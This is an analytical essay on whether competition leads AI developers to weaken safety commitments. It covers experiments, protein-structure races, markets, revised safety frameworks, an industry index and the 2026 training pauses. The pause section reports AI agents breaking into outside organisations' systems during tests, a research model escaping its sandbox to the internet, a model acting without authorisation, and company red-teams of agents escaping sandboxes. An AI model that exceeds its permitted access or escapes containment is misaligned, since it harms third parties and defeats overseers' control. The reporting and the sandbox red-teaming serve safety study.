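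People in the 10% group chose unsafe more often. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age and sex.

A rival's last move predicted a player's next move better than the level of risk did. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 70%. In another version, which allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the effect was much smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may therefore be two players settling into the same habits.

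The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out how the player began the race. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

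Even if the effect is real, fear may not be the cause. No company can move more slowly than 1 step a round, so a player who is behind can never catch up by being safe, and a player who loses has no setback to worry about. Someone who calmly worked out the payoffs would also take more risks when behind. A general taste for risk did not explain much either. Before the race, each participant chose among six coin-flip gambles, and the choice did not predict how unsafely they played later.

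Every player in this experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether people take more risks in a race than alone. An older experiment, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), did make that comparison. People gathered evidence and then guessed the answer to a puzzle. Those who competed to answer first gathered less evidence than those who worked alone, and their guesses were less accurate. A race can therefore make people careless, at least when the only consequence is a wrong answer.

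An experiment with a £2 prize cannot show how often an AI company would cut corners, because companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and much more to lose. In the experiment's AI race, a setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm rivals and the public. The experiment is more useful as a warning that two companies may not hold back even when each can see what the other is doing. Players could see every move their rival made, and most still did not settle into playing safe.

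### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

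Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its behaviour changed with the level of danger far more than people's did. The researchers also grouped players by their sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. Humans showed all 11, while every Opus 5 player followed one of two.

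The difference in variety comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The human data come from 340 people with different habits and ideas about the game. The data for each model come from 60 copies of that model with the same instructions, which is closer to one person playing 60 times. The result is a good reason not to use a single model as a substitute for a crowd of people, but it does not show that people in general are less predictable than AI.

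It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They did not run this full test on the seven models in the main comparison. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When it described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

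A low score in this game therefore does not show that a model is safe or how the company that built it would behave. Anthropic's models were among the most cautious players, but the game had no customers, investors or data-centre bills. The study is more relevant to companies that plan to let AI agents make competitive decisions, because two models given identical rules can behave in opposite ways.

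### Scientists who race to publish

Better evidence about real stakes comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Credit goes mainly to the first team to publish, and teams usually cannot see how far their rivals have got. Taking more time generally produces a better structure but raises the risk that another team will publish first. Every structure goes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores it on objective measures such as how fine a detail the data can show.

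Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before work on it began. They used facts such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The higher-ranked proteins were about 60% more likely to attract two teams at once. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

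But important proteins might just be harder to work on. To separate difficulty from haste, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to determine structures for as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their work should have dropped as much on important proteins as other scientists' work did.

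Among teams under less pressure to publish first, quality fell much less for important proteins, and the scientists spent slightly longer on them. By comparing these teams with those competing to publish, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made scientists finish the most promising protein structures over four months sooner, cutting the usual time by about 20%. They estimate that it also lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom third.

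The same scientist did worse work on her promising projects than on her others, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins cannot explain the pattern. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who believed their project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that a team that comes second in a scientific race receives 21% fewer citations, a real but modest penalty. If that is enough to make careful scientists hurry, a contest for billions of dollars could plausibly do the same to AI companies. But AI companies can earn money without coming first, and they can improve a product after release.

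The harm is also different. Later teams redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The executives who want AI development to slow down, by contrast, are worried about mistakes that nobody could correct afterwards.

### Does the market reward safety?

Unlike protein scientists, who compete for credit, companies compete for customers, who can refuse to buy something dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument about customers in a post on 15 September 2026, when he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" for setting AI products apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). *Alignment* here means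 that a system does what its users intend.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that users will drop systems that act against their wishes, and that developers that fail to fix the problem will fall behind. He added that companies face heavy legal liability if their systems cause harm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that market pressure will hold companies to account.

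Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta's own product, Muse, saying that Meta had postponed its release by several months to make it safer, without first asking other companies to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can hold a product back without waiting for its rivals. It doesn't show that customers rewarded Meta for it. Meta also has an interest in avoiding an industry-wide slowdown.

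Customers sometimes reward businesses for being less safe. In New York State, private garages test whether vehicles pollute too much, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined more than 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers wanted to pass, and mostly other people breathed the extra pollution. Garages had few ways to attract business other than leniency because the state restricted what they could charge.

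A study of English hospitals found that competition can also save lives. From 2006, the government let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could not compete on price. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), the economists Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few. After the reform, death rates improved more where there was more competition, and costs did not rise. Critics dispute the finding, partly because it relies heavily on deaths from heart attacks, and people having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. The economists treat those deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run overall.

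An earlier reform of the same health service had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and family doctors, and could compete on price. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but hospital death rates were not public. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but deaths after heart attacks rose. Hospitals seem to have sacrificed quality of care that buyers couldn't see in order to shorten waiting times.

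Patients bore the harm in both periods, so they had every reason to want safe hospitals. The periods differed in how much buyers knew about quality and whether a hospital could win business with a lower price. The drivers in New York knew exactly what they were getting, but they preferred the lenient garage because other people bore the harm. Competition is therefore most likely to improve safety when buyers can recognise the danger and would also suffer from it.

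Even expert buyers can miss a danger. Boeing developed its 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee's final report, in 2020, named the financial pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the causes.

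Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, but only after passengers had died. The case cannot show how often competition leads to such failures. Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, Airbus faced the same rivalry without a similar disaster, and flying became much safer during decades of fierce competition between the two companies.

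### Which dangers an AI customer would notice

Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that hurt the customer. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files or leaks a company's data, the customer notices, pays for the damage and can switch to a rival. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix such faults, and competition probably makes them try harder.

Customer pressure for safety works much less well when a model does exactly what its user wants and someone else suffers. A person who uses a model to break into other people's computers has no complaint about the product, and the victims were never customers. If a developer makes its model refuse more of these requests, the model will also refuse some harmless ones by mistake, and the developer may lose business to a more permissive rival.

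The most serious dangers are the hardest for buyers to judge. A large company can test a model on its own work before paying for it, but those tests would probably miss a fault that appears once in millions of uses, or only in a more capable successor. AI companies also compete on price, as English hospitals did in the 1990s, which tempts them to save money on whatever buyers can't see. Published results from independent tests could help, but only with dangers the tests can detect.

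Liability, the other half of Zuckerberg's argument, can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so they lose the same amount whether the damages are just enough to bankrupt it or ten times that.

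## What happened to the companies' written safety promises?

Even if customers and courts don't hold a company responsible for the dangers it poses to other people, the company can try to bind itself. Since 2018, frontier developers have published promises to stop competing, pause development or withhold a model under certain conditions. These promises are voluntary, so the companies can rewrite them, and several have. Comparing the versions shows which promises they were no longer willing to make.

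### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

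This is the most demanding promise in this section, because it would have required OpenAI to leave the race altogether. But OpenAI would also have decided which rival counted as safety-conscious and how close that rival was to building AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a check on the company's incentives, along with a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

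OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that left out the 2018 charter's clause about helping a rival to build AGI first (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on its website in June, so the company's position is unclear. Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Following the clause would instead help one company to get it first.

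### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The first version stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced beyond the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

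The pledge had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

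Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but protecting model weights against theft by hostile states became an industry recommendation. The new version also drops the old pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

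Anthropic can therefore still pause under its policy, but it has promised to do so only while it is well ahead. It may not often be well ahead, since the lead changes hands quickly. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

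Anthropic also raised the threshold at which AI-driven research counts as dangerous. It had promised that if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company would write a case explaining how it had made the risks acceptable. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to write such a case.

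In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. It also promised to try to match any rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. The safety goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades itself on them in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons.

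Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the piece said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. The written exception supports Karnofsky, but employees who describe such a promise as binding will mislead anyone who has not read the exception.

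### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. It covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. At the "Critical" level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

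In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on what it would do if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it could then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, provided that it

- had rigorously confirmed what the rival had done,
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
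- announced the change publicly, and
- kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, its own safeguards prevent less harm. It wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That condition stops OpenAI from being less careful than the rival, but it lets the least careful developer set the level that OpenAI has to beat. The second condition is also easy for each company to meet on its own, because each could correctly judge that its release would add little to the existing danger, even if all the releases together added a lot.

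Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, listed pausing development or deployment as a response if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Reviewers saw the same weakness in every developer's framework: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

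In Fudenberg and Koh's model of repeated choices, conditional promises can hold firms to a safe pace, as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. But the firms also have to start slowly, and a rule that only covers when a company may relax doesn't make them do that.

### What the companies signed at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

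The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had kept that promise. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed at Seoul. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai have not.

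A published framework can still leave a company free to do as it likes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises it on safety, although the board can reverse the decision.

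The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is the hardest to check, because each company sets its own limit. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what came later. A company that will delay only while it has a significant lead could still go ahead with a model whose risks it has not reduced to the level it wanted. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now state in a published report that a model's risk is unacceptably high and still justify releasing it.

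### From months of testing to days

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, but others had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports.

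OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its testing more efficient, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In the framework, it similarly explained that advances in training had let it release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Human experts would do slower checks mainly to confirm the automated results or investigate unclear ones.

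The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need less checking. But some evidence takes a long time to gather. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If companies release models every few months, they will rarely have this sort of evidence about the model they are about to sell.

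Tests before release can also come too late for people already exposed to a model inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

### Nine companies, graded

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in up to six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The overall grade is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

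| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In this area, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges.

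The institute is itself an advocate. It organised a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted every indicator in their area equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade.

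The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The reviewers also had to take companies' statements as true, and could not judge practices that companies hide well, such as how much they spend on protecting their model weights.

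These problems affect the grades more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. Some reviewers made claims that go beyond what those documents support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's policy leaves room for such a release but does not show that the company plans one.

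### Did competition cause the changes?

OpenAI's clause about rivals is plainly a response to competition. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had changed its policy because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, but Anthropic's announcement gives a more complicated explanation.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to economic growth and competitiveness. It also doubted that a single company could build the safeguards that more capable models would need. The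 think tank RAND says it is "currently not possible" to meet its highest standard for protecting model weights, which is designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

A company without rivals could have kept its pledge despite these difficulties. It could have waited, as the old policy required, for better tests and for someone to invent the missing safeguards. Waiting would still have been expensive, because a monopolist also has investors and data-centre bills. But the reason Anthropic gives in its new policy for not waiting is that less responsible developers could take the lead. The difficulties made it likely that the pledge would require Anthropic to wait, and competition does much to explain why it was unwilling to.

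The old policy also had a flaw that had little to do with rivals. Crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to decide that its models had not crossed it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do over a pledge it would probably not have kept. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but "doesn't seem wrong".

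OpenAI gave a different sort of reason for another change in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that testing models for their ability to spread disinformation, previously mandatory, was now voluntary. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. The change might also have saved time, but OpenAI's explanation does not depend on what rivals do, and neither do Altman's comments about sharing AGI.

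A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its real ones. A company that just wants to earn more may blame its competitors, because that sounds better than admitting that a promise had become too expensive.

Competition has also helped some promises spread. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Meta and xAI later published their own, and Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used only inside the company. Companies have been willing to copy one another's tests, reports and procedures. They have retreated mainly from promises that could have stopped them from building or selling a model.

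### Handing the lead to less careful rivals

Anthropic defends its retreat by arguing that a pause by a careful company would make no one safer if careless ones carried on. It says it would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, while the most dangerous models would come from companies with weaker safeguards. In his November 2026 essay announcing a six-week delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

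The argument is sound if the rivals are less careful and having the company at the front makes the outcome safer. A rival can step in when a company holds back. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

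The index partly supports the claim about careless rivals. Anthropic scores far above xAI and DeepSeek, but only 0.38 points above OpenAI and 0.65 above Google DeepMind. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind took the lead during a pause, the new leader would be only modestly less careful by this measure. The defence is more convincing if a company graded F would benefit most.

Nearly every company can also use the same defence. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI to xAI, and any American company to China. Only the least careful developer cannot use it, and that developer is the least likely to stop. Each company also judges for itself how careful it is, with billions of dollars at stake.

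The companies complain about the race, but Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." In his view, they could have asked governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law, but they spent years stalling regulation. A law would have bound their rivals too, so a careful company could have kept its promise without losing its lead.

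In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers, while Anthropic sought amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which makes developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to promise to pause.

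Tegmark's criticism therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, though it applies to both. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund answered that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for strong rules. They thought its efforts so far fell short, though they acknowledged that the political climate made such efforts difficult.

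By November, Amodei was asking for much of what Tegmark had in mind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, with regulators able to block a model's release as well as its training or use inside a company. Such a law would restore the pause that Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier and extend it to the company's American rivals. It would not bind developers in China, so Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would still apply.

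## What did the pauses of 2026 show about slowing down alone?

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held back models or training without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Yet early that year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Semafor reported their view when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. One executive defended that change by saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

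### What stopped, and for how long

Several of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Models often practise inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computer system meant to keep them off the internet.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Cost, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
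| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Claude Mythos | Use by selected partners | About four months | The model could find software flaws by itself | A good part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Claude broke into outside systems during tests | Pauses could delay revenue |
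| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release; its largest planned training run | Sales of existing models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| Meta, disclosed 15 September | Release of a Muse model | Work to make the model safer | Several months | Safety and security concerns | – |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Security work | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | "A real competitive cost" |
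| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sales of existing models | Shelved | The model acted without authorisation in internal tests | – |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller research projects; product releases | At least six weeks, to January | No incident | "Substantial" |

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, according to KTVU. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's pauses to August. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. A week later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns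 about it.

Most of the training pauses have ended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, although some high-risk training environments were still off. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic's pretraining delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety by January.

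OpenAI made good use of its 11-day pause by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported them to the software's makers before it restarted training.

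But the company would have needed those repairs whatever it thought about the race. A developer whose agents have just broken into a stranger's computers has to find out how it happened, and it faces lawsuits and angry customers if it happens again. Stopping for a week or two to do this is like an airline grounding planes after a fault. It shows that competition does not force a company to carry on regardless, but stopping for repairs is easier than slowing down because the technology as a whole is moving too fast.

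Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test, since Mathur reports Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted it, but the motives were still mixed. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, saying it wanted to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay a month later gave better alignment as a second purpose. Protecting trade secrets serves the company as well as the public, and a rival that stole a new model's weights would erase Anthropic's lead faster than a six-week delay would.

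### The price of six weeks

Amodei puts the gap between American frontier developers at a "few months". If that means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a leader's advantage. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese models. The median model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, about as long as the delay.

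These comparisons probably exaggerate the loss. They assume that six weeks without pretraining delays the finished model by six weeks, but Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that this work will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. For example, a better training method discovered in December could shorten the January run or produce a stronger model.

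OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a quarter of the median time a model leads the index. OpenAI hasn't explained how it concluded that the pause had "a real competitive cost", and it benefits if people believe the pause set it back a lot, because it uses the example to argue for common standards. The longest restraint of the year was Anthropic's, which held back Mythos for four months. No model since GPT-4 has led the index for that long, so a company that gave up four months at the front would usually expect to lose its place. Anthropic gave up less than that because its partners and staff could use the model in the meantime.

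### While the others carried on

Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Gan's model of three competing companies predicts this behaviour, because in his baseline the other two ignore a small slowdown by the third.

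Anthropic, too, kept selling new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches points out that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. The company has also held back some newer models from general release until it can better detect misuse. That could reduce its sales sooner than the pretraining delay will.

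There is little sign so far that pausing lost any company business. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow sharply in the third quarter, when it paused some of its training, but thezvi gives other explanations, including complaints about how the Fable model retains customers' data, disappointment with several Opus models and the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also paused training that quarter, and Anthropic still struggled by comparison. Customers cannot yet have noticed the pretraining delay. The model would have needed months more work before going on sale, so any lost business would come in 2027.

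Investors seemed untroubled, but their reaction is hard to interpret because the shares were already rising fast before Amodei's essay, and index funds had to buy on the day of the essay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profil's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24% from that low to $91.88. They gained another 15.9% on the day of the essay.

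Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as that passage drew attention, Mynavi News reports. Some buyers of Anthropic's stock may have cared more about what software Claude could replace than about when the next model would start training.

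### What each company will do by itself

In June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both companies were then talking about what others should do, but the incidents of July and August changed the discussion.

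*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that extra time was now worth having because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

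He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, required other companies in democratic countries to take part and their governments to help. The third required cooperation with authoritarian governments. The essay therefore committed Anthropic to letting outsiders watch its work, but not to slowing down unless others did too.

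*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a law and announced the pretraining delay, the transfer of staff to safety work and the 14-day rule. None of these three measures depended on what rivals did. thezvi had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to slow down beyond admitting evaluators. The November measures show that this was slightly too pessimistic.

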